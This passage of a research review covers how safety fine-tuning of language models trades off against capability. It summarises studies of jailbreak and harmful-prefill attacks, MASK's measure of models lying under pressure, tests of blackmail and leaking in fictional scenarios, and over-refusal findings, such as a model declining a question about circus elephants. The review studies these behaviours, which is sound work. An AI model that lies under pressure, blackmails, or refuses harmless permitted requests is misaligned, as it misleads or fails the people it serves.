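Several other studies compare capability with how models behave under attack, under pressure or as agents. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares GPQA scores with resistance to attacks from a public competition. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how readily agents turn to dangerous capabilities. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) first puts a model under pressure to make a false statement, then asks about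 the same fact neutrally to find out what the model believes. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) combines MMLU and GPQA into one score and compares it with two kinds of safe behaviour.

| Source | Capability measure | Safety measure | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | GPQA | Resisting attacks | R² of 0.097, or about 0.3 in size |
| *PropensityBench* | Chatbot Arena rating | Avoiding dangerous capabilities | 0.10 |
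| *The MASK Benchmark* | Training compute | Not lying under pressure | −0.60 |
| *Safety, or Just Capability?* | MMLU and GPQA | Resisting jailbreaks | 0.34 |
| *Safety, or Just Capability?* | MMLU and GPQA | Not blackmailing or leaking in fictional scenarios | −0.16 |

None of these correlations is strongly positive. In MASK, training compute had a correlation of 0.87 with the accuracy of models' beliefs, so larger models knew more without being more honest. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which scores answers to human-rights scenarios, has a similar result for recent models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 0.09 lower on avoiding harm.

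However, the exact values can change considerably with the set of models tested. *Safety, or Just Capability?* describes an apparent trade-off between two agent-safety tests, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. The correlation of −0.16 in the table was −0.44 before the researchers added 19 newer models, and the uncertainty range includes both values.

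A model's developer may predict its safety better than its general capability does. *Safety, or Just Capability?* found that models with similar MMLU and GPQA scores differed in safety by developer. The UK AI Security Institute attributes differences in safeguards mostly to the effort companies put into them. Its experts needed 10 minutes to find an attack that worked across many biological misuse requests on one leading system, and more than seven hours on another released six months later. Some of that effort goes into monitoring systems outside the model, so training data doesn't explain all of the difference in safeguards.

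### One test under two headings

TruthfulQA shows how far the answer depends on labels.

| Source | How it treats TruthfulQA |
|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, *More is Less* | A general task |
| Lambert and colleagues, *Tülu 3* | Knowledge |
| Desai and colleagues | Knowledge |
| Ivison and colleagues, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* | A category of its own, truthfulness |
| Ren and colleagues, *Safetywashing* | A safety benchmark that turns out to track capability |

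*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, also lists it as a safety test, alongside the jailbreak test HarmBench.

TruthfulQA can reasonably be called a knowledge test, since rejecting a myth requires knowing that it is false. But its relationship with capability has changed. *The MASK Benchmark* notes that larger models at first did worse on TruthfulQA, because they repeated misconceptions more often, and that still larger models later did better.

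The label also affects the contrast in *More is Less*, where TruthfulQA scores varied more than scores on the other general tests. For Llama-2-7B, the TruthfulQA score ranged from 41% to 48% across the recipes, while the average of the other four tests stayed between 53% and 55%.

### Why a correlation across models can't settle the question

*Safetywashing* compares different models, whereas a developer choosing training data compares versions of the same model. The two comparisons can give opposite impressions and still be consistent. In this invented example, a developer trains models of three sizes with each of two data recipes, A and B, which give the same capability scores at each size.

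| Model | Capability, either recipe | Safety with A | Safety with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40 | 50 | 20 |
| Medium | 60 | 65 | 35 |
| Large | 80 | 80 | 50 |

Within each recipe, the more capable model is always safer, so the correlation between safety and capability is 1. Yet switching any of the models from A to B lowers its safety score by 30 points and leaves its capability unchanged. When all six versions are analyzed together, the correlation is still about 0.6, close to the figure for Chatbot Arena. The developer could not use capability scores to choose between the recipes, even though an observer would conclude that safety tracks capability.

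A near-zero correlation between safety and capability scores across models doesn't show that safety data has no effect on capability. If the developers of the most capable models also spend the most on safety, the two scores could rise together across the industry even if safety training slightly lowers capability in every model.

Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may work well for comparing calibration methods on a single model, although it is misleading across models. Their practical objection is that researchers often stop holding the model constant once a benchmark becomes popular, and then improve their scores by using a bigger model. That is a good reason to distrust announcements of safety progress, but it doesn't show that a general benchmark can identify good safety data.

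*RSI Arena* (2026) comes closer to the developer's situation. Ten AI agents each trained a version of the same base model, with instructions that didn't mention safety. On StrongREJECT, which measures how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests, seven of the versions scored 12.2 or lower. The versions trained by Gemini, Grok and Muse agents scored 43.6, 34.4 and 31.4, compared with 16.9 for the base model. Starting from the same base model therefore didn't determine how safe the versions were. However, the agents may have changed more than the training data, so the result doesn't isolate the data's effect.

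### What a sound test needs

To test directly whether safety scores follow capability, researchers would train copies of one model on different candidate datasets, keep everything else fixed, and measure the safety and capability of every checkpoint (a saved version of the model). *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) shows that the results can depend on which checkpoint researchers choose. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on ordinary tasks such as maths and science questions, and tested them after each of five passes over the data. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two passes and less common later. By the end, the two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as at the start, but someone who stopped after two passes could have reported serious damage. They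 recommend choosing the training settings by accuracy on the task, as a developer would in practice.

The checkpoints also have to produce coherent answers, because incoherence can distort safety scores in either direction. After training on the multiple-choice questions in ARC, a Qwen model answered many safety prompts with a single letter, and an automated judge, Llama Guard, marked many of these replies as unsafe. The base model in *RSI Arena*, however, did well on two safety tests because it seldom gave a coherent answer.

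Over-refusal needs its own score on the same checkpoints. In *RSI Arena*, a version trained by a Step agent had the lowest risk on the FORTRESS test but refused 22.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 2.4% for NVIDIA's own instruction-tuned model.

Each recipe also needs several training runs with different random seeds, the numbers that control chance in training. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated each run five times with the same data and settings. In the most extreme case, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 73% of harmful requests after one run and 82% after another. Part of that gap came from randomness in generating the answers.

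A nine-point range over five runs implies a standard deviation of roughly 4 points. With that much variation, comparing one run per recipe can't reliably detect a difference smaller than about 11 points, while five runs per recipe lower the limit to about 6. One run per recipe would be enough to detect the 43-point gap between two of the Llama-2-7B recipes in *More is Less*, but not to reliably detect the 10-point lead of Self+RM on Llama-3.1-8B.

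Finally, the capability tests must detect what the training stage changes. In Ivison and colleagues' preference training, coding and instruction-following scores changed far more than MMLU scores. A researcher can check a test's sensitivity by adding a dataset that should change its score, such as the code-only preference data that gave the best HumanEval result in Djuhera and colleagues' comparison.

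Test format also matters. Desai and colleagues looked at why some benchmarks rank models alike and found that grading by a language model was a much stronger predictor than a shared subject. A multiple-choice test of refusal grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with refusal tests that ask for written answers. Comparing multiple-choice knowledge tests with written refusal tests therefore mixes a difference in subject with a difference in format. Adding a capability test with written answers, graded by a language model in the same way as the safety answers, would help separate the two effects.

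## Why does it matter which model wrote the safety examples?

The small models in *More is Less* became safest when a reward model picked the best and worst of their own answers (the Self+RM recipe). That experiment couldn't show how which model wrote the examples affected the same models' general ability. Later experiments on reasoning models measured both safety and general ability, and in many of them, changing which model wrote the safety examples affected reasoning more than safety.

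A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Developers often train this ability first and add safety training afterwards. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, gave that name to the reasoning ability lost in the second stage. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it in terms of the model's reasoning score $J$ with its weights before safety training, $\theta_0$, and after it, $\theta$:

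$$\text{safety tax} = \max\big(0,\; J(\theta_0) - J(\theta)\big)$$

### What safety training costs a reasoning model

Huang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train s1.1-32B, a Qwen chat model with extra training on written-out reasoning, on 1,000 safety examples from one of two datasets. DirectRefusal puts the same short thought before every refusal. SafeChain contains long chains of thought from a DeepSeek reasoning model.

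| Model | Reasoning average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen chat model | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal removed nearly all the harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than the chat model it came from.

Training on SafeChain lowered a DeepSeek model's score on the science test GPQA by only 1 point, compared with 7 points for s1.1-32B, a model of the same size. A related DeepSeek model had written SafeChain, so Huang and colleagues conjectured that safety data does less damage when it resembles what the student model would write anyway. SFT makes every token of an example more likely, so if the example's wording and reasoning differ from the student's own, training has to change many patterns that the student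 also uses for mathematics.

The evidence for this was weak. The usual version of GPQA has 198 questions, so a 1-point loss is two questions, and the standard error of each score is about 3.5 points. The DeepSeek model's rate of harmful answers also fell less, from 50.7% to 42.1%, so familiar text may simply have taught it less overall.

### Rewording the same examples

Xie, Huang and colleagues tested the conjecture more directly in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). They had s1.1-7B, the model they were about to train, rewrite existing safety examples in its own words, and they kept the original where a rewrite ran too long or turned into commentary on the task. They then trained one copy of the model on the original examples and another on the reworded ones, with the same settings. Before safety training, the model scored 57.8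 on reasoning and 38.3 on safety.

| Dataset | Reasoning: original → reworded | Safety: original → reworded |
|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 → 48.7 | 99.5 → 96.3 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 → 42.3 | 98.4 → 98.4 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 → 44.1 | 98.4 → 98.1 |

Rewording hardly changed safety but kept reasoning scores up to 30 points higher. However, both datasets with large gains follow a template. DirectRefusal repeats one thought, and R1-ACT puts every chain of thought into the same three steps. STAR-1, which reasons from written safety policies, gained only 3.4 points. Rewording breaks up a template as well as changing which model wrote the examples, so much of the benefit may come from variety. Even after rewording, all three datasets still lowered reasoning scores by at least 9 points.

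### ThinkSafe: the model writes its own refusals

Rewording needs a safe answer to start from. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, do without one, on the assumption that a model that complies with harmful requests can often still identify them as harmful. Their method has four steps:

1. Take a frozen copy of the model and put an instruction before each harmful prompt, such as "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt."
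2. Sample the copy's chain of thought and answer. For harmless prompts, do the same without the instruction.
3. Run a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, on the results and discard anything it marks as unsafe.
4. Train the model on the rest by SFT, leaving out the instruction, so that it learns to refuse without one.

Lee and colleagues justify this with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution $P$ is from another, $Q$:

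$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

It is zero when the two are identical. Let $p$ be the model's distribution over answers to a prompt, $\alpha$ the share of those answers that pass the safety filter, and $p^+$ the model's distribution over the passing answers alone. For any distribution $r$ of safe answers that a developer might train on,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(r\,\|\,p) = -\log\alpha + D_{\text{KL}}(r\,\|\,p^+)$$

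Giving only safe answers makes the first term unavoidable. The second is zero only when the training answers have the same distribution as the model's own safe answers. Suppose a model complies with a burglary request 60% of the time, refuses curtly 30% of the time and refuses with an explanation 10% of the time. Keeping only its own refusals gives a mix of 75% curt and 25% explained, with a divergence of 0.92. A teacher whose refusals are 25% curt and 75% explained gives a divergence of 1.47, although its answers are no safer.

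This result is about distance from the model, so it doesn't guarantee anything about reasoning scores. The refusal instruction can also change the mix of refusals, so ThinkSafe's answers to harmful prompts may not reach that minimum distance.

Lee and colleagues used LoRA to train seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. On Qwen3-8B, ThinkSafe cut harmful answers on the HarmBench test from 35.1% to 9.1%, while average reasoning rose from 76.1% to 78.4%. Reasoning also rose with examples from other models, to 78.7% after SafeChain and 78.6% after STAR-1. DirectRefusal never lowered these models' reasoning by more than 5 points, although it had lowered s1.1-32B's by 31 when Huang and colleagues updated all its weights. The size of the reasoning loss therefore depends heavily on the model and the training settings. SafeChain did make Qwen3-8B less safe, raising harmful answers on StrongREJECT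 from 4.5% to 39.0%.

The strongest evidence that authorship matters comes from an experiment in which Lee and colleagues swapped safety data between two models of similar size, Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek's R1-Distill-1.5B. Each model wrote safety data by the same procedure and was then trained on the other's data. Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning score fell by 22.6 points, compared with half a point when it trained on its own data. R1-Distill-1.5B's weaker reasoning can't fully explain the loss, because Qwen3-1.7B fell from about 65% to about 42%, well below the 54% that R1-Distill-1.5B scored before safety training.

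The choice of outside model also matters. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that a student model's safety depended on its teacher model, though not in proportion to the teacher's size, and that students of smaller teachers lost more general ability.

Having a model write its own safety examples isn't enough to make it safe. When Lee and colleagues left out the refusal instruction and kept only prompts for which all five sampled answers were safe, Qwen3-8B became no safer. The filter mostly kept prompts that the model already handled well. A prompt that the model answers safely 40% of the time has only about a 1% chance of passing.

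### OPSA: correcting answers as the model writes them

ThinkSafe has the model write its safety examples before training. As SFT changes the model, those fixed answers gradually become off-policy. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that this mismatch adds to the safety tax. Their method, OPSA, has the model write new answers throughout training.

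The student writes an answer to a prompt with no special instruction. The teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, then processes the same prompt and answer with an extra text in front, called the safety context. For a harmful prompt, the context orders a refusal. For a harmless one, it orders a direct and complete answer. At every token, both models assign probabilities to what could come next, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's:

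$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{q}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid q)}\;\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\text{KL}}\Big(p_{\bar\theta}(\cdot\mid c_q,q,y_{<t})\;\Big\|\;p_\theta(\cdot\mid q,y_{<t})\Big)$$

Here $q$ is a prompt, $y$ is an answer written by the student $p_\theta$, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of that answer before token $t$. The teacher is $p_{\bar\theta}$, and $c_q$ is the context that only the teacher receives. The loss sums the divergence between the teacher's and the student's next-token probabilities at each token of the student's answer. The main experiments average this divergence with the one in the opposite direction.

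Suppose the student starts its answer to the burglary request with "Sure" 80% of the time and "I" 20% of the time, while the teacher's probabilities are 5% and 95%. The divergence at that token is 1.34. At a later comma to which both models assign a high probability, the divergence is close to zero, so the comma has almost no effect on training. SFT would count the two tokens equally.

The teacher has to be safer than the student for this to work. Fu and colleagues measure this difference with the teacher flip rate, the share of harmful prompts for which adding the context turns an unsafe answer into a safe one. They had GPT-5.5 write 30 candidate contexts and compared three in training. On Qwen3-0.6B, the flip rate was 11% for a one-line request to refuse silently and 77.5% for a stricter text that also ruled out partial help and academic discussion. In all three models tested, a higher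 flip rate meant fewer harmful answers after training.

In their appendix, Fu and colleagues report that Qwen3-0.6B's refusals on WildBenign, a set of harmless prompts, rose from 0.3% with the weakest context to 23.5% with the strongest, and Qwen3-1.7B's rose from 0% to 19%. These increases don't match their statement that over-refusal did not rise with the flip rate.

The main comparison covers five models, with full fine-tuning for both methods. Each cell below shows the model's starting score, its score after ThinkSafe and its score after OPSA.

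| Model | Harmful answers (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Reasoning and coding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9 / 19.0 / 15.4 | 1.7 / 14.8 / 6.4 | 51.7 / 44.3 / 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2 / 13.8 / 3.9 | 0.2 / 4.6 / 11.9 | 71.4 / 67.8 / 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3 / 1.1 / 1.9 | 0.8 / 8.1 / 6.2 | 84.0 / 83.3 / 86.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 73.3 / 42.0 / 32.3 | 0.7 / 13.9 / 6.3 | 61.2 / 57.6 / 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 54.8 / 10.0 / 8.8 | 0.3 / 8.0 / 4.1 | 73.0 / 71.1 / 71.8 |

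The paper's headline gains over ThinkSafe are 8.85 points on R1-Distill-1.5B and 5.49 on Qwen3-0.6B, measured on a composite safety score that weights harmful answers at 60% and over-refusal at 40%. On Qwen3-0.6B, more than half the gain comes from refusing fewer harmless prompts.

*Harmfulness.* OPSA gave fewer harmful answers than ThinkSafe on four of the five models. On Qwen3-8B, both had already fallen below 2%.

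*Over-refusal.* With OPSA, four models refused fewer harmless prompts than with ThinkSafe, but Qwen3-1.7B refused more than twice as many. Both methods made every model refuse more harmless prompts than its original version did.

OPSA had a higher average reasoning score than ThinkSafe on all five models, but on three of them it still scored lower than the starting model. Qwen3-8B's gain came entirely from the two coding tests, while its mathematics and science scores fell slightly.

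### Why the first few tokens carry so much weight

Fu and colleagues attribute OPSA's advantage to where in the response the correction falls. On 500 harmful prompts, the divergence between the teacher and the untrained Qwen3-0.6B was highest in the first 10 tokens of the response and had faded by about the 30th. It was especially large on opening words such as "Sure" and "Certainly".

This builds on what Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) call shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They found that Meta's Llama-2-7B chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful prompts in their test. They then forced the base version, which had no safety training, to begin its answers with similar phrases.

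| Forced opening | Harmful answers, Llama-2-7B base | Harmful answers, Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

People who write "I apologize, but I cannot" seldom go on to do what they just refused, and a model can learn that pattern in pretraining. A model can therefore do well on ordinary safety tests even if safety training changes little more than the opening of its answers. Qi and colleagues found that this is largely what happens. On harmful answers, the safety-trained and base models differed much more in the first few tokens than in later ones.

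They regard this as a weakness. When they supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%. SFT on refusals seldom prepares a model for this, because people don't write examples that begin by complying and then stop. OPSA can produce such examples by itself. Early in training, the student's own answers often begin by complying, and the teacher corrects them from that point. That may be why OPSA did best against attacks that supply a harmful opening. On R1-Distill-1.5B, these attacks succeeded 3.6% of the time on average, compared with 14.3% for ThinkSafe. But OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models against PAIR, an attack that keeps rewriting the prompt in response to the model's answers.

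Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EOPSA*, found that the more of an unsafe answer the student had already written, the less often the teacher could bring it to a safe end. They also found that about 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the divergence. Most of those tokens had nothing to do with safety, because the safety context had changed the teacher's style as well as its judgement.

Their method cuts the student's answers short while the teacher is unreliable and trains only on tokens that signal a change of course, such as "But", "check" or "illegal". On Qwen3-1.7B, this used about 7 tokens per example instead of OPSA's 797. Safe responses to harmful prompts rose from 88.7% to 91.2%, and the reasoning average rose from 59.9% to 61.7%. But the distinction between safety tokens and other tokens isn't sharp. When Liu and colleagues trained only on function words and punctuation, safe responses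 still rose from 54.4% to 75.6%.

### How much on-policy training adds

Liu and colleagues also ran ThinkSafe and OPSA themselves, on three models. Each cell shows the score after ThinkSafe and then after OPSA.

| Model | Safe responses to harmful prompts | Over-refusal | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 79.5% / 88.7% | 2.6% / 10.6% | 60.3% / 59.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.0% / 96.7% | 2.8% / 6.4% | 74.1% / 73.6% |
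| R1-Distill-7B | 70.4% / 93.4% | 4.2% / 12.6% | 64.8% / 65.7% |

Safety did improve, but over-refusal at least doubled on every model, and the differences in reasoning are too small to show that either method is better.

Lee and colleagues made a similar comparison on Qwen3-0.6B, between ThinkSafe and on-policy self-distillation with their own, simpler refusal instruction. The two methods were about equally safe. The reasoning score was 45.7% with on-policy training and 44.0% with ThinkSafe, but on-policy training took 37 hours, compared with 3 for ThinkSafe. Adding a penalty for drifting from the original model on harmless prompts raised ThinkSafe's reasoning score to 45.5%, and training still took under three and a half hours. So having the model write the examples seems to matter more for reasoning than having it rewrite them throughout training.

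### Is the benefit specific to safety?

Much of the benefit of training a model on its own answers isn't specific to safety. Lambert and colleagues found that adding on-policy data, meaning answers from the model being trained, to Tülu 3's general preference training raised average performance above what other models' answers achieved alone. On-policy self-distillation began as a way to teach reasoning, with a teacher that receives a verified solution. Safety training has no such solution to give the teacher, so Fu and colleagues needed the flip rate to choose a context.

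Chat models can suffer this damage too. In *PolicyAlign*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of teaching a written safety policy to the chat model Qwen2.5-7B. SFT on a stronger model's safe answers cut its score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, from 53.4% to 40.4%. On-policy self-distillation, in which the teacher is given the safety policy in its context, left the score at 54.2%. The average attack success rate (ASR) was similar, at 8.0% for SFT and 7.0% for self-distillation. In a separate test with a finance policy, SFT lowered accuracy on financial questions from 42.0% to 35.3%, while self-distillation kept it at 42.0%. These comparisons change both the training method and which model wrote the answers, so they can't separate the two effects.

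Self-distillation can also fail badly. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) worked with models that take both images and text, and gave the teacher a "constitution", a written set of safety principles. Qwen3-VL-4B became safer but drifted into short, cautious answers, because the constitution had made the teacher terse and the student copied that too. It beat the original model in only 25% of helpfulness comparisons. When asked about the training of circus elephants, the original described the methods and the objections to them, while the new version declined and offered to discuss elephant welfare.

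Wen and colleagues therefore retrain the teacher before using it. They have stronger models write safety answers and the original model rewrite them, then mix these with the original model's own answers to general prompts. When they left out the self-generated answers, safety stayed about the same, but the score on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, fell from 72.7% to 64.6%.

This looks like the reverse of *More is Less*, where the source of the answers changed safety but barely changed general averages. One difference is that the ablation here most likely removed general examples and left the safety examples in place, because Wen and colleagues' algorithm uses the model's own unedited answers only for prompts outside the safety set. Removing general examples would be expected to reduce general ability, regardless of where the safety answers came from.

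The training method matters too. In SFT, a clear refusal teaches refusal whichever model wrote it, so safety can be high even when another model's wording damages reasoning. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a mismatch in style or a bad label can teach the model something other than safety. The general tests also differ. Those in *More is Less* are mostly multiple-choice, while MATH500 needs a long solution, which gives a change in reasoning habits many chances to cause an error.

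To test this explanation, researchers could train copies of one model on the same prompts, with SFT and with DPO, and independently vary which model wrote the safety answers and which wrote the general answers. If the explanation is right, changing which model wrote the safety answers should mainly affect long-form reasoning under SFT and safety under DPO.

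## How should safety examples be mixed with general ones?

Most developers train on safety and general examples together, so they must decide how much of the data should be about safety. In Tülu 3's supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the share was 12%, or 110,983 of 939,344 prompts. Removing those prompts lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's safety score and changed little else. Lambert and colleagues summarize this result as "Safety is Orthogonal", but it was unusual among the data removals they tested.

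| Data removed | Share of prompts | Safety score | Average of the other 11 scores | Largest changes elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 93.1 | 57.1 | |
| Safety | 12% | 74.7 | 56.5 | DROP −1.9, IFEval −1.8 |
| WildChat | 11% | 95.2 | 55.6 | AlpacaEval −4.9, IFEval −2.7 |
| Persona prompts | 30% | 93.9 | 55.3 | IFEval −19.2 |
| Maths | 36% | 93.5 | 55.0 | GSM8K −12.1, MATH −8.0 |

WildChat is a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The persona prompts are meant to teach maths, coding and instruction following, and GPT-4o wrote them from the viewpoints of many invented people. DROP tests reading comprehension, and AlpacaEval uses a language model to compare answers to everyday requests.

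Some of these changes are too small to trust. Lambert and colleagues also trained on the full mix five times with different random seeds, and the average of all 12 scores ranged from 59.8 to 60.1. Removing the safety data lowered that average by 2.1 points, but three quarters of the fall came from the safety score. The small fall in the other 11 scores is probably overstated, because the full model in the table is the best of the five runs. Compared with a typical run, the fall would be about 0.3 points, no more than a change of seed can produce.

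The seed results don't cover individual tests, so it isn't clear whether the falls of nearly 2 points on DROP and IFEval are real. The HumanEval score also fell by 1.7 points, but that is only about three of the test's 164 problems. Removing data also makes the training set smaller, and Lambert and colleagues found that the average generally rises with more SFT data, so some loss would be likely whatever the removed examples taught. Training the 70-billion-parameter model with three different seeds gave averages from 70.0 to 72.6, so a single run per mix could not have detected a half-point effect at that size.

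The safety data may have done so little harm partly because it includes harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, so it also teaches the model when to help. Lambert and colleagues report that contrastive prompts, which are harmless but resemble requests the model should refuse, helped prevent over-refusal, though they give no figures.

### Adding safety data to Olmo 3

The training mix for Olmo 3's chat model has almost the same number of safety prompts but is more than twice as large, so they make up 5% of it. While choosing the mix, Ettinger and colleagues tested each category by adding up to 100,000 of its examples to a base of 100,000, so the added safety data could make up half of the total.

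In the trials for the chat model, safety data lowered the general average from 29.0 to 27.0, the worst result of the eight categories. The results table has no safety score, so a developer relying on it alone would have left out the safety data. Ettinger and colleagues kept at least some of every dataset.

Most of the fall came from HumanEval, which dropped from 23.2 to 14.0, and IFEval, which dropped from 61.7 to 56.0. Other kinds of data had similar side effects. Instruction-following examples lowered HumanEval to 14.6, and maths examples lowered IFEval to 54.0. A large amount of any one category seems to weaken other skills.

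In the trials for Olmo 3's reasoning model, adding safety data raised the average score from 39.2 to 40.9. Nearly all the gain came from AlpacaEval, which rose from 19.0 to 33.0. The base mix consisted of reasoning problems, and each of the other datasets the team added also raised the AlpacaEval score. The model probably benefited from more varied prompts, whether or not they concerned safety.

The finished models show that a similar share of safety data can produce very different safety scores.

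| Model | Safety share of SFT prompts | Safety after SFT | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, 7B | 5% | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| Chat, 32B | 5% | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| Thinking, 7B | 4% | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| Thinking, 32B | 4% | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 |

After SFT, the thinking models scored 24 to 27 points lower on safety than the chat models, although both sets of safety prompts came from the same three datasets. One difference is that DeepSeek's R1 wrote the thinking models' safety answers and their chains of thought. Ettinger and colleagues built the chat model by giving the thinking model just one more round of SFT, which raised the safety score at 7 billion parameters from 65.8 to 89.5.

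Safety also rose during a stage whose training data had no safety category. When the team extended the 32-billion-parameter thinking model's reinforcement learning from 750 to 2,300 steps, its safety score climbed from 68.8 to 83.6. Some of the chat prompts at this stage came from Tülu 3's SFT mix, so they may have included a few safety prompts. Ettinger and colleagues don't explain the rise.

### Safety training for a finished model

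Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, started from chat models that their developers had already finished. Their safety data was about 4,000 jailbreak prompts from a dataset called SafeEdit, with safe answers that GPT-4 wrote and people corrected where necessary. They compared three kinds of SFT:

- full training, which updates all the weights, on the safety data alone
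- full training on the safety data plus 12,000 general examples from OpenOrca, a collection of GPT-4 answers
- LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, on the safety data alone

The attack success rate (ASR) in the table is for WildJailbreak, the hardest of the three jailbreak tests for most of the trained models. MT-Bench rates conversations from 1 to 10.

| Model and training | ASR | MMLU | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MT-Bench |
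|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B**, before | 18.3% | 54.5 | 45.8 | 68.6 | 7.4 |
| Full, safety only | 0.05% | 9.3 | 32.6 | 66.3 | 6.1 |
| Full, mixed | 15.3% | 63.4 | 42.0 | 64.6 | 7.1 |
| LoRA, safety only | 0.45% | 53.5 | 45.6 | 68.4 | 7.3 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B**, before | 40.1% | 70.4 | 71.2 | 80.9 | 7.7 |
| Full, safety only | 0.05% | 67.2 | 60.4 | 79.7 | 6.6 |
| Full, mixed | 16.3% | 68.8 | 61.4 | 79.9 | 6.8 |
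| LoRA, safety only | 7.8% | 69.5 | 70.2 | 81.2 | 7.6 |

Llama's fall to 9.3 on MMLU probably reflects how it answered rather than a catastrophic loss of knowledge. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that had forgotten everything would still score about 25 by guessing. Mou and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it starts with the right letter, so a model that refuses, or begins with a sentence, gets no credit. They also checked answers by hand and found that the models with this problem often refused harmless requests.

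Other results support this explanation. Full training with direct preference optimization (DPO) on safety data alone cut Llama's MMLU score to 11.8 but left its MATH-500 score unchanged at 45.8. The original model's MMLU score also depends on how the model is tested, since Lambert and colleagues measured 71.2 when they let the same model reason before answering. Mixing in OpenOrca raised the MMLU score above its starting point, perhaps because it taught the model to answer in the expected form.

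Qwen's loss in mathematics is harder to dismiss. Its MATH-500 score fell by 11 points after full training on safety data, and adding general examples from OpenOrca recovered only one point. OpenOrca's answers are off-policy, like the safety answers, and other experiments have shown that training on another model's answers can reduce mathematical performance. The general data may therefore have caused some of the harm it was meant to prevent. Mou and colleagues did not test this by training a model on OpenOrca alone.

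Mixing also weakened safety. Llama lost most of its gain on WildJailbreak, although the mixed models in the table still had ASRs of only 2% to 3% on the other two jailbreak tests. DPO on the safety pairs alone lowered Llama's ASR on WildJailbreak to 6.5%, but DPO with 12,000 helpfulness pairs mixed in left it at 21.2%, slightly worse than before training.

LoRA gave the best balance between safety and general capability for both models. On Mistral-7B, full training on safety data cut the MATH-500 score from 10.0 to 0.4, while LoRA raised it to 12.6 but lowered MMLU by 3 points. Mou and colleagues also split the jailbreaks into three groups and used LoRA to train on one group after another. Llama's attack success rate fell from 18.3% to 10.8%, then 5.8%, then 1.5%, while its MMLU score fell by less than a point.

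The comparison lacks LoRA runs on the mixed data, so it isn't clear whether general examples would weaken LoRA's safety gains in the same way. The learning rates also differed, at 1e-6 for full training and 1e-5 for LoRA.

### How much general data, and which kind?

Mou and colleagues also varied the amount of general data in full training. They mixed 4,000 safety examples with between 4,000 and 20,000 examples from OpenOrca, so the safety share ranged from 50% to 17%. More general data protected general ability better but reduced the safety gain.

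They then compared OpenOrca with two other general datasets, UltraChat and LIMA. The LIMA mix gave the largest safety gain and the largest drop in general capability, and the OpenOrca mix gave the smallest of each. But LIMA has only 1,030 examples, while they drew 10,000 from each of the others, so safety examples made up about 80% of the LIMA mix and 29% of each of the other two. This larger share could explain LIMA's result even if the general datasets were equal in quality.

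Mou and colleagues used LoRA to train Llama on 4,000 finance examples and on 4,000 coding examples, and both sets lowered general performance more than the safety examples did. This is some evidence that safety is easier to add than other skills, though it comes from one model and one dataset per subject.

Over-refusal is the main gap in these results. Mou and colleagues report no score for it and mention it only for models that went through full training on safety data. The LoRA models' MT-Bench scores suggest they still answered ordinary requests, but MT-Bench has just 80 conversations and doesn't include the borderline prompts that cause most over-refusal.

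### Why the two results differ

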